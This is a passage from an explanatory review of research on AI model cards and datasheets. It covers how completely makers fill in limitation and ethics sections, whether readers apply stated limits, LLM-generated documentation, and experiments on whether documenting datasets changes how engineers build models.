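| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

These differences are large, but the rating method partly favoured the card. Emails scored highly if they used varied arguments about data, risks, benefits and mitigations, which the card set out under clear headings, ready to copy. Participants could support or oppose the system, with no right answer, so the ratings can't show whether anyone applied a limit correctly. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision, and Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards can replace detailed reports.

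Bracamonte and colleagues found that non-experts considered longer model cards harder to understand than a short one, although the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Other researchers found that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand a risk better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". A card for OpenAI's classifier could therefore warn that the classifier misses about 39 of every 100 abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 10 to 16 of every 100 for other groups.

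### Whether readers apply a stated limit

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports the experiment closest to a direct test. The 225 participants, recruited online, each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images, or identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus a warning whenever a case was a type the AI often got wrong. The AI was simulated so that everyone who used it saw the same number of errors.

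Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones. For hotel reviews, the other ten cases were of two kinds. Five had fewer than 50 words, and the AI got two of them right. The other five had more than three exclamation marks, and it got one right. The warnings included the AI's accuracy for each kind, 40% and 20% respectively.

A review is either genuine or fake, so people who believed the warnings could have reversed the AI's answer whenever one appeared. They would then have been right on three of the five short reviews with warnings and four of the other five, and scored 26 out of 30 overall, or 87%. The AI alone scored 73%. On average, people with the warnings did worse than the AI alone, and on the ten reviews with warnings they did not do significantly better than people who saw no warnings. The warnings describe the same sort of limit as "not for text shorter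 than 100 tokens". Such a warning would help a buyer who can choose another model, but it did not help people who had to judge the review anyway and were poor at spotting fakes themselves.

The results for the birds were different. The AI usually confused red-bellied with red-headed woodpeckers, and people who saw only its answers often accepted the mistakes. Those who also saw the warning did significantly better, as did people with no AI. They could tell from the picture which bird it was.

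In the experiment, warnings significantly improved accuracy for only one of the six groups they covered, the woodpeckers. Each condition had only about 25 people, and each person saw only five cases from each group, so the experiment could have missed smaller benefits. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that warnings can improve decisions. In two of the three tasks, people with the AI and warnings were more accurate than people working alone, but in no task were they significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without warnings. The setup was also unusually favourable to warnings, because each one appeared next to the case it concerned, whereas someone who had read a model card would have to remember the limit, perhaps months later.

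People seem to be better at using a score to avoid a bad system than to rely on a good one. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let participants hand decisions to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When participants could see each system's accuracy, they mostly avoided the poor ones, though less reliably when most of the systems were poor. In a further condition, they also saw a score for the quality of each system's data. They still avoided the poor systems, but handed over only about 58% of decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about 20% less than they could have. A maker might reasonably worry that disclosing limits will put people off a good product as well as a bad one. However, the study used numerical scores, which are easier to compare across products than written statements of limits.

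*Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2014), a well-designed medical trial, randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a research summary with or without a short passage on its limitations. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the passage and 4.6 without. The 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 0.7 points. The clinicians had all led or co-written clinical trials, and their low scores suggest that they were already sceptical. The passages may also have been too vague to matter. One referred to "the small sample sizes and methodological quality of the included studies", from which a doctor cannot work out how much to discount the result.

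Evidence on general AI disclaimers is weak. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a student survey of 52 people, found that the placement of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one, so the question probably did not measure influence well.

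Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether people who read a model card remember its limits later and apply them correctly to new cases. Nobody seems to have measured what people miss when they choose a dataset from its datasheet, either. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), which proposes a new layout, tested quick comprehension and preference, and acknowledges that neither directly measures whether people make better choices. A proper test would not be difficult. Researchers could give two groups the same card, with one limit removed for the second group, and a week later ask both whether they would use the model for several jobs, some within the limit and some outside it.

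### Writing for a named reader

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that a company should start by identifying who will read a document and what decision it will inform. Investors, governments, campaigners and researchers make different decisions, and some want to know about the model, others about the whole system or the company. A benchmark score may help a customer but mean little to a policymaker. Both writers come from corporate sustainability reporting and have ties to Partnership on AI, whose recommendations they discuss. They argue from experience and do not test whether naming the reader improves a document.

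When a document doesn't name its audience, readers may disagree about whom it is for. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes interviews in which people could not agree on the audience for prototype AI model labels. One participant thought the technical presentation would interest only developers. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) asserts, without data, that parents, teachers and clinicians are unlikely to consult technical reports when they choose an AI system. It calls for something like a nutrition label, with links to the detailed evidence.

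A document written for one audience leaves out details that other readers need. Aspen Institute's *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (2024) includes a plain description of a model's training, which says that the data came from the internet before December 2023 and that nobody monitored the process by hand. The Institute accepts that this would not be enough for AI researchers, but thinks it gives policy staff enough to ask follow-up questions.

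The main argument against tailoring documents is that it makes them harder to compare. One expert interviewed by Crisan and colleagues insisted that standardisation was a critical part of model cards. A company can avoid this problem by keeping one full set of results and writing a separate summary for each group of readers, provided that it selects the results relevant to that group's decisions. For Anthropic's tests on self-harm, a summary for people who use claude.ai should give the result with the default instructions, while a summary for companies that build their own products on the model should give the result without those instructions.

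## How complete the documents are, and why so much is left blank

The case for documentation depends on makers fully stating the limits of their datasets and models. Researchers have mostly tested whether they do by measuring completeness, the share of a template's sections that a document fills in. A complete document can still be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got. High completeness would therefore prove little about makers' candour, though low completeness is fairly direct evidence that they don't state the limits fully.

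### Hugging Face in 2022

On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a model card. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues report that the models with cards drew 90.5% of all downloads. They searched each card for keywords to find out which of the usual sections it contained. The table gives the percentage of cards with each section.

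| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Citation | 14.4 | 67 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

Only about 7% of all models on the site, including those with no card, had a limitations section. Developers of popular models did better, but 61 of the top 100 cards still had no limitations section and 53 had no evaluation section. The training section is probably the most common because developers already know what they did, which makes it the easiest to write. To fill in the other sections, they may have to run new tests, and the results could put users off.

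These figures measure whether a section is present, not how good it is. A section that reads only "this model may be biased" counts as a limitations section, while a detailed warning in unusual words might not. Liang and colleagues point out that their keywords assigned 89.5% of sections to a category, but that doesn't show the assignments were correct.

The team also used software to group similar sentences into themes, which gives some idea of the content. Among all limitations sections, 30.1% discussed limits of the data, 27.2% discussed limits of the model, and 11.6% contained a disclaimer. Among those for the 100 most downloaded models, the figures were 51.4%, 54.0% and 89.2%, so only about 20 of those 100 cards had a limitations section that discussed the data. Some of the disclaimers are useful, such as a warning not to treat a medical model as a diagnostic tool. Others mainly protect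 the developer, for instance by making anyone who deploys the model responsible for reducing its risks. Evaluation sections tended to give results for a whole test set without breaking them down by group, so even a card with an evaluation section could omit the kind of disparity that *Gender Shades* found.

Liang and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for the type of model, the share of model cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section was rising by about 0.2 points. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so the decline may reflect an influx of less experienced uploaders more than a change in approach by established developers.

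### What researchers found when they read the documents

Three months before that survey, Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues took random samples of 378 model cards and 321 dataset cards from Hugging Face and read them for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). They found that headings in the model cards often had nothing under them. A section on intended use appeared in 52.4% of the model cards but was empty in 31% of all model cards, so only about 21% had any content there. For training data, 57.7% had the heading and about 27% had something under it.

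That last figure is compatible with the much higher 74.3% for training in the keyword survey, because Liang and colleagues also counted descriptions of settings and procedures as training sections. Only 32.7% of the training sections discussed the data itself, which is about 24% of all cards.

The results for limitations are harder to reconcile. The original template's sections on ethical considerations and on caveats each appeared in only one of the 378 hand-read cards (0.3%). Oreamuno and colleagues sorted sections by that template, which has no section called "Limitations", so they probably counted some warnings under other sections. Still, the omissions could matter to users. The card for a model that imitated the tweets of Mike Pence, the former US vice president, had no ethical considerations or caveats, although anyone who used the model in a product might have faced legal trouble.

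Dataset documentation was worse, with only 28.5% of the 6,758 datasets having a card. Hugging Face enforced a standard template, so every card had the main headings, but uploaders often left the sections blank. The section describing the data had at least some content in 68% of cards, the section on how the makers created it in 17%, and the section on considerations for using it, where biases and known limitations belong, in 9%. Only 12% of the cards identified the people who labelled the data.

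When developers do write about ethics, they rarely go into detail. For *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues analysed 265 documents from Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code, after removing those that repeated each other's ethics text. About half discussed risks in the model's behaviour, such as biased or offensive output. Of these, 75.3% only mentioned the risk briefly, 18.5% gave an example and 6.2%, or roughly eight documents, reported test results. One of the better cards, for a program that detects toxic comments, has a table of the program's performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities.

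Much of the text was boilerplate. Twenty-one documents contained the same sentence, which begins "Significant research has explored bias and fairness issues with language models". Advice on reducing risks was often just as generic, and only 34.7% of the documents that offered any gave users something specific to do, such as filtering the model's output. Typical documentation is presumably thinner, because every document in this sample discussed ethics and most came from popular projects.

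*Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) assesses 25 randomly chosen datasets from the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its rubric is based on the standards of archivists and data curators, who look after data for long-term use, and has 19 dimensions, including consent, representativeness and whether the makers verified where their data came from. Six of the datasets had no datasheet or similar document. The other 19 had one, but all had gaps or unclear answers, and some makers had altered the standard questions in ways that left out essential details.

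Quality was also hard to measure with the rubric. When three raters judged one team's discussion of ethics against the higher of the rubric's two standards, one said it met the standard fully, one partly, and one not at all. Some of the disagreement came from vocabulary. Data curators call data reliable if they accurately represent the facts, but one rater gave full marks for reliability because the dataset's makers had a maintenance plan. As the researchers clarified the instructions for raters, the share of ratings in dispute fell from 32% in the training round to 7% in the last round. Experts can therefore learn to agree on quality, but this takes a lot of work even for 25 datasets, which helps explain why surveys of thousands of cards only count sections.

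### What has changed since 2022

Model cards have become more common, and developers of popular models may mention risks more often. Detailed accounts of limits still seem scarce.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that 67% of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face had a card by 2025. The median card had 238 words, but lengths ranged from 11 characters to about 2.8 million words, so the mean is a poor guide to typical length. The paper also found that cards for fine-tuned models tend to be shorter than those of their parent models and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Weaknesses inherited from the parent model are therefore easier to miss.

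*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), by Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, found more complete documentation. It examined 100 Hugging Face cards for models of various types and sizes, and more than 90% covered the model's architecture, the computing power it needs and its test results. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias or out-of-scope uses, though often superficially. In 2022, 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section. The difference is too large to be progress alone, and the samples also differ, since the Atlas covers 100 cards and the earlier survey included every neglected upload on the site. In both, cards covered technical details much more often than limits.

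A smaller count from November 2026 is also somewhat encouraging. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards had explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. In 2022, 39 of the top 100 cards covered limitations, which is a narrower category. With only 18 cards in the newer count, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 84%, so the improvement could be large or very small. At least one of the 12 cards describes a model from 2022, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4.

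The most recent large count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), is less encouraging. The researchers selected the 97,940 of 2.9 million Hugging Face models that had more than 100 downloads. They used a free tool to turn the information about each model into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model and what is known about it. The lists contained all the basic fields needed to identify a model, but information on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was sparse or missing.

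The tool may have reported some of these gaps by mistake. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for usage information alone. A person would recognise a section called "Things to watch out for" as a list of limits, but software that looks for standard fields could miss it. A regulator or buyer who wanted to compare thousands of models automatically would have the same difficulty.

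*ES-Trace* (2026) cites another study, which covered 61,665 model cards and found an ethics section in 16.8% of them. The share was only 0.3% in the hand-read sample from 2022, but much of the difference could come from what each team counted as an ethics section. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 keyword survey with the same method, so we can't tell whether limitations sections are becoming more common, or how quickly.

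### Why makers leave sections blank

Readers cannot tell from an empty section whether its author was busy, ignorant or hiding something. The best evidence on the reasons comes from *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of 14 people who work with data at one large technology company. The researchers interviewed each person, asked them to fill in a 15-page form with all the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used, and then interviewed them again. Only one of the 11 completed forms that the team analysed had consistently detailed answers.

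Participants complained about how long documentation took, but most spent between 30 minutes and three hours, which is not much compared with the work of building a dataset. A Hugging Face employee who wrote detailed model cards for 42 models in an experiment needed about 40 minutes for each. The lack of reward is probably a bigger obstacle. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork", one participant said, explaining that the job was to ship products.

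Many participants also didn't know whom they were writing for. They left terms unexplained and gave answers of a few words, as if the reader were a colleague on the same team. They mostly wanted to record whether they had permission to use a dataset, and gave little thought to whether anyone should use it or what might go wrong. Most didn't connect the questions with fairness or harm until the interviewer prompted them. Five people answered the question about unsuitable uses with some version of "no". One objected to speculating about harm, arguing that people could abuse any data.

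Participants sometimes didn't know the answers. People who trained models often didn't know how another team had collected the data, and the engineers who supplied the data didn't know how others would label or use it. Participants who couldn't answer a question usually left it blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one asked a colleague for help.

The form also didn't suit the way these people worked. Ten of the 14 chose data that arrive continuously, although datasheets are meant for fixed datasets. One of them struggled with a question about the collection period because the company had been collecting the data since it was founded. Several regarded their code as the most trustworthy record of a dataset, since a separate document soon goes out of date. They wanted documentation built into the software they already used, with irrelevant questions filtered out.

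The law can encourage or discourage documentation. One participant hoped that datasheets would protect engineers from disciplinary action by showing that they had handled data properly. But nearly all the datasets in the study were for internal use, and publishing a document is riskier because a customer, competitor or claimant may read it. Mamirov and colleagues argue that detailed disclosure can also reveal a company's training methods and data sources. A company might therefore keep good internal records but publish very little.

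This study is better evidence of what discourages people from filling in datasheets than of how good real datasheets are. The participants were unpaid volunteers who answered every question at once, after the dataset existed, whereas Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the questions and answering them during the work. Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. Two of these five researchers helped write the original datasheet proposal, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

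In a Hugging Face user study cited by Liang and colleagues, people found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. Mamirov and colleagues suggest that often none of the engineers, safety staff or communications teams is clearly responsible for the documentation, and that competing templates leave developers unsure what to include. The machine-learning researchers who tried the REAL ML exercises feared that admitting limitations would get their papers rejected.

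A study cited in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found that developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. This is more worrying for the case for documentation than omissions caused by lack of time, which may be fairly trivial and which better tools and more time would help fix. If developers choose what to leave out, the missing limits could be the most important ones. None of the counts of sections can show why developers left limits out.

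### Whether software should write the answers

Most of the people Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted software to do as much of the documentation as possible. But Gebru and colleagues wanted the datasheet questions to prompt reflection, so they would have considered a datasheet completed without thought a failure, even if every answer were correct.

Automation makes documents more complete. In 2022, 639 model cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building software had inserted text in 542 of them, generally with an estimate of carbon emissions. Without those 542, the share of cards with such a section would have been 0.3% instead of 2.0%. Software can estimate emissions from the computing it runs, but it has no comparable way to determine whether people consented to the use of their photographs.

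Language models can also automate written answers. In *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024), Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot tested this on 12 published papers that each describe a dataset. Their program splits a paper into passages and finds those most relevant to a question, such as who labelled the data. A language model then answers from those passages alone, and further prompts refine the answer or sort it into a category. The researchers compared the results with descriptions they had written by hand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models.

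| Information | GPT-3.5 | Flan-UL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 81.2 | 69.1 |
| Funding | 100 | 91.7 |
| Possible bias | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| How the makers checked the labels | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Licence | 8.3 | 25.0 |

GPT-3.5 got the licence right for only one paper in 12, largely because it confused the dataset's licence with the paper's. That mistake is dangerous for a firm that relies on the answer. An answer also counted as correct if the model rightly reported that the paper lacked the information, so the 83.3% score for bias doesn't mean that the papers usually discussed bias.

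Both models are now several generations old. Current ones would surely make fewer mistakes, but omissions may be harder to eliminate. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating model cards and data cards, found that one newer model, Qwen3-30B, almost never invented information but left out about 21% of the fields in the reference cards. All the models did worse on data cards than on model cards, because authors write little in their papers about privacy and maintenance, and a better language model can't recover decisions that nobody wrote down. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) describes the same difficulty with bills of materials, which are hard to generate because the required data are missing.

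The two sides of this dispute have different aims. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues want records that a search engine can index, a buyer can compare and an official can check for compliance. Their program suits those purposes if someone checks the important answers. It doesn't make a dataset's creators reconsider how they collect their data, but it's usually too late for that once there is a paper to read.

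Heger and colleagues propose that software fill in simple facts, attach legal approvals and remind people when an answer may be out of date, while people still answer the questions about harm and unsuitable uses. This division seems sensible. Hugging Face could, for instance, fill in a model's version and file size automatically but leave the limitations section to the developer.

Developers might also use a language model to write the limitations section. It could easily produce a few paragraphs on possible bias that would satisfy a keyword search and make the card look complete. A buyer can tell from a blank section that the developer has provided nothing, but could mistake generic text for the result of testing.

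## Whether documentation changes how models are built

The third premise in the case for documentation is that writing down the limits of a model or dataset changes what builders do. An author might reconsider the design while writing the document, and the next engineer might read it and avoid training a model on unsuitable data.

In both cases someone has to notice a problem, decide that it matters, choose a remedy that works, and have the time and authority to apply it. Two small experiments, one on reading documentation and one on writing it, come closest to testing whether this happens, but neither compared the resulting models. Jigsaw's toxicity scorer improved between versions, but this isn't clear evidence that its model card helped, because users had noticed the bias before the card existed.

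### Engineers who read a datasheet

Boyd's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, reports an experiment with 23 people who worked with machine learning. They had three and a half years' experience on average, and eight were students. In July 2020 each received a brief from a national chain of jewellery shops, which wanted a program to detect faces in its shops and then another to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour.

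Everyone also received 171 photographs. Boyd described them as a random sample of a larger dataset, but had chosen them so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. Eleven randomly chosen participants also got a datasheet. Participants had 25 minutes to plan whether and how to use the data, thinking aloud as they worked on their own computers. Boyd told them that the study was about unfamiliar training data and did not mention ethics. The interview that followed covered the participant's plan, then the model's likely uses, and finally whether the participant had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

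The table shows when people first raised an ethical issue.

| First mention | With datasheet (11 people) | Without datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 participants opened the datasheet without encouragement, which surprised Boyd. Three of them exclaimed at its length and turned to something else, but came back when they had questions about the data. The person who never opened it was the only one in the study who never raised an issue.

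Seven out of 11 is nearly twice the rate of four out of 12, but the groups are so small that chance could easily explain the gap. A two-sided Fisher exact test gives a p-value of about 0.22, meaning that if the datasheet had no effect, more than a fifth of such experiments would still produce a split at least this uneven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, a study would need roughly 40 to 50 people in each group.

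Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Two did so at the answer on confidentiality, where they read that users of a photo-sharing site may have posted pictures of other people without permission. The other two began to wonder about bias while reading about where the photographs came from and how the makers had sampled them.

Much further down, Boyd's datasheet also warned plainly that the data might not represent the population by skin colour, age and gender, and might have too few faces with very dark skin. Few dataset makers are so frank, so the experiment tests a good datasheet rather than a typical one. Yet none of the four was reading that warning when they first raised an issue. Similar numbers in the two groups raised the skew itself unprompted, five in the datasheet group and four in the other.

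One likely reason is that anyone who scrolled through the photographs could see that most of them showed white men. A datasheet should be more useful for facts that the files don't show, such as whether anyone consented. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd may also have mattered, because they were in the news and probably made both groups more ready than usual to think about race and policing. One participant without a datasheet almost immediately brought up "Coded Bias", Buolamwini's project on face recognition.

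Boyd also concedes that the two groups may have noticed problems equally often. People with a datasheet may simply have concluded from it that ethical matters were part of the job and worth mentioning. That would still be useful in a company, where a problem an engineer keeps quiet about is unlikely to get fixed.

### Two people with the same datasheet

The thesis describes two readers in detail. One, an engineer, spent more than nine minutes talking through the ethical issues, longer than anyone else in the study. The engineer was at first somewhat reassured that a datasheet existed, because it suggested that someone had already discussed the concerns. A poor document could falsely reassure readers in the same way.

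But the engineer questioned nearly everything in the datasheet. The photographs had permissive licences, which seemed to make using them legal but not necessarily right. The engineer asked why the makers had deleted some images, since deletions can introduce bias. GitHub keeps earlier versions of its files, so an embarrassing picture could stay available there after the makers removed it. The datasheet also stated that every image contained a face. The engineer asked how the makers knew, because if they had used software to check, the dataset might contain only faces that software can already recognise easily. Labeled Faces in the Wild has much the same weakness.

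The other reader, an engineer, called face detection "fun and scary" within the first minute, then treated the task as purely technical. The engineer read the whole datasheet in order and joked that most of it didn't matter for the purpose. The engineer then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's potential impact on the people in it, saw that the answer was "No", and remarked, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". A dataset maker worried about appearances might well have left that answer blank, which would have been much easier to skim past.

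Both cases show that a datasheet can prompt useful thinking in people with very different attitudes. Boyd chose the cases as contrasting examples, so they aren't evidence of how often this happens.

### Noticing a problem and fixing it

Nobody in Boyd's experiment trained a model, but the participants did discuss what they would do, mostly in the interview. The commonest proposal was to change the mix of people in the training data. They disagreed about what the new mix should be:

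- the same as the shop's customers or its location
- equal numbers from every group
- the same as the US population
- the same as the population of criminals
- whatever mix makes the model about equally accurate for each group.

These aims lead to different datasets. A dataset that matched the US population would still have far fewer Black faces than white ones, so a model trained on it might remain worse at recognising Black people. Matching the criminal population would be even worse, because records of who has offended partly reflect whom the police chose to stop.

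Some of the proposed methods were also poor, so an engineer who notices the right problem may still build a bad model. One participant without a datasheet looked for a way to darken the skin in existing photographs of white people. A participant with a datasheet had the same idea but dropped it after realising that facial features also differ.

Four participants considered replacing the dataset, and all four had the datasheet. On its own, that comparison gives a p-value of about 0.04, but Boyd could have made many other comparisons from the same sessions, and some would look striking by chance. The one participant who considered stopping the whole project had no datasheet.

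The experiment could be extended fairly easily to measure any change in the product. Both groups could go on to train their face detectors, and researchers could then test the detectors on a balanced set of photographs and compare the error rates for darker-skinned women.

### Turning documents into requirements

Companies tend to act on an engineer's good intentions only if someone writes them into the plan. Software teams do this with requirements, which are statements of what a system must do or what conditions it must meet. If limits from a model card or datasheet became requirements, they could influence a product even if most of the team never read the original document.

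*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) analysed more than 1,200 sentences from ten model cards and ten datasheets to see how much of the necessary information they contain. On average, 83% of the sentences in the model cards and 88% of those in the datasheets were relevant under criteria drawn from an international standard for requirements. The documents were chosen as good examples, mostly from research that cited the original proposals, so an average card on Hugging Face would probably do much worse.

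The team then rewrote the relevant sentences in three established formats. EARS, the simplest, uses set patterns built around the word "shall". Rupp's template also allows "should" and "may". Volere, the most elaborate, has separate fields for risks, assumptions and open issues. Some information converts easily. For example, the makers of a chest X-ray dataset had left out any image containing protected health information, and the team turned this into a rule that such images shall be excluded.

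Limitations were much harder to convert into requirements. Meta tested its Llama 2 model only in English. A requirement that "the model shall be tested in multiple languages" would misstate what the card reports, and neither EARS nor Rupp's template has a natural way to record that something is missing. EARS also loses expressions of uncertainty. One datasheet describes its data as "believed to be more representative", and rewriting this with "shall" would turn the belief into a fact. Across the 20 documents, EARS captured between 37% and 79% of the relevant sentences and Rupp's template between 41% and 80%. Volere captured all of them, but only because it has room for supporting facts that aren't requirements.

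A team that used one of the simpler formats could therefore carry over a model's functions but leave out the weaknesses that ought to change the design. It is probably better to write a new product requirement for each limit. For the Llama 2 example, this might be "the product shall pass any message that is not in English to a member of staff". The card doesn't include that requirement, so somebody has to think of it. Peng and colleagues extracted requirements but did not use them to build or alter a system, so their study shows only that the documentation contains information that requirements can be drawn from.

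### Engineers who write a model card

In Boyd's interviews, eight of the 12 people without a datasheet said nothing about ethics while they worked. All eight raised an ethical issue once they were answering questions, three of them before Boyd asked about ethics. Datasheets and model cards are largely lists of questions, so filling one in might have a similar effect.

Documentation doesn't always change how models are built. Most of the practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study filled in a datasheet without thinking of fairness or harm until an interviewer prompted them. A question from a person waiting for a reply may be harder to dismiss than one on a form. Boyd suspects that even a spoken question would lose its effect if it came up at every meeting, and suggests asking at irregular intervals so that engineers don't answer "no" out of habit.

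Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, studied what developers write on their own and when software prompts them. They first checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original model-card template. The sample included 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, 24 model cards from GitHub, 28 documents from companies, and 30 ordinary GitHub descriptions that did not mention model cards.

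Hugging Face displays every model's description under the label "Model Card" and publishes instructions for writing one. On average, its cards held about as much information as ordinary GitHub descriptions, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. This suggests that the label and instructions weren't enough to change habits. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves, were better. But careful developers may be more likely to choose model cards, so this doesn't show that the format made them careful.

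Even the better cards were often shallow. Of all 132 documents, 35% discussed ethics or bias, but under 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical issue or gave supporting measurements. One company wrote in its card that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model. This may not work, because a model can use information correlated with race, such as a postcode. Measuring errors by group would have shown whether it had worked.

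Bhat and colleagues concluded that encouragement to document a model has to come while people are building it, so they made a tool called DocML. It works inside a computational notebook, a file that combines code, results and notes. Data scientists do much of their work in these notebooks. DocML shows the sections of a model card in a panel beside the code. Pointing at a section's title brings up a short description of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples. DocML warns anyone who exports a card with empty sections. It also connects sections of the card to the code they describe, so a writer can check one against the other.

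Bhat and colleagues tested DocML by randomly splitting 16 people with notebook experience into two groups of eight, only one of which used the tool. Both groups had learned about model cards beforehand. Everyone received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted the code in three places, but nobody warned them about the errors. In the first task, participants chose between two models and completed the card for their choice. In the second, they built a new model from the same data and updated the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

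Three people with the tool added something about ethics, and nobody without it did. One described the sensitive characteristics the model used and how deploying it might affect two particular groups. The other two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity. People without the tool wrote mainly about the model's performance and how they had tested it. Those with the tool tended to add fewer sections, but more of what they wrote concerned the model's purpose and setting.

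This is weak evidence. The difference between three out of eight and none out of eight has a two-sided p-value of 0.20. A technical fault also prevented one of the three people who wrote about ethics from using DocML until the end of the second task. If that person counts as having worked without it, the comparison is two out of seven against one out of nine.

The tool didn't make the cards more accurate either. Each person had three planted errors to correct, for a total of 24 per group. The group with DocML corrected nine and the group without it corrected ten. Such a small difference is no evidence that prompts about ethics took time away from checking the facts, although they may do so when people have only 40 minutes.

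The experiment suggests that knowing about model cards isn't enough to get people to write about ethics. The eight people without the tool had just learned about model cards, and none of them did. A heading on the screen at the right moment may influence people more than earlier instruction, though filling in the section under a heading takes less thought than spotting an issue unaided.

Bhat and colleagues compared the documents and watched how people worked, but they did not examine whether anyone changed a model because of what they had written, which is the question most relevant to the third premise. For example, two people wrote that their model used race and ethnicity. Writing that down might lead someone to reconsider the choice, test the model without those features, or decide that they were justified. Bhat and colleagues also acknowledge that a short laboratory session cannot show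 how prompts work over months of ordinary development.

### Documentation as a process

The most developed case for the idea that writing documentation changes how models are built comes from ABOUT ML (Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles). It is a project of Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and campaign groups. AIhub's *The Partnership on AI launches initiative to enhance machine learning transparency* (2019) reported the project's launch and its goal of prompting "a thoughtful process" of creating machine-learning systems.

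Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* treats documentation as both an object and a process. The finished document informs readers, while the process of writing it is supposed to make a team think about the ethics of each step and keep it from skipping any. Colleagues can also use the written answers to hold the team accountable later. For this to work, a team has to start early, because some information is permanently lost if documentation begins after development. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Process Guide* therefore arranges its questions by phase, from design to maintenance.

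The project's advice on recording a dataset's purpose shows how documentation could change a system. A team that records why it created a dataset can check later whether its work has drifted from that purpose, and it should carry out a new review if the purpose changes or expands. The jewellery chain's plan would have called for a new review, because finding a face in a picture is a very different task from judging whether the person is behaving suspiciously, and a collection of portraits doesn't show what suspicious behaviour looks like.

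These benefits are plausible, but the project's guidance asserts them without testing them. It also acknowledges that the process needs money, staff and support from senior managers. Many practitioners who struggle with documentation lack these resources. Partnership on AI also warns that a cumbersome document may end up serving only to protect the builder from liability.

The project has tried its recommendations with organisations. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) describes a pilot with the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid. The centre runs a voluntary review for models that predict crises. An aid organisation submits a model card and other documents, then technical and ethical reviewers assess the model. In four workshops, the centre's staff and the project's team looked for ways to improve the review.

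Staff also answered surveys about what documentation did for them, three people before the pilot and four midway through it. All of them said it helped to pass on knowledge, improved collaboration and increased users' trust. Only two people in each survey said it helped them consider questions of fairness and bias that they had not considered before, one of the least common answers. The ranking means little with so few people, and the surveys collected opinions about benefits rather than measuring them. But the answers fit Heger and colleagues' interviews, where practitioners valued documents mainly for practical reasons.

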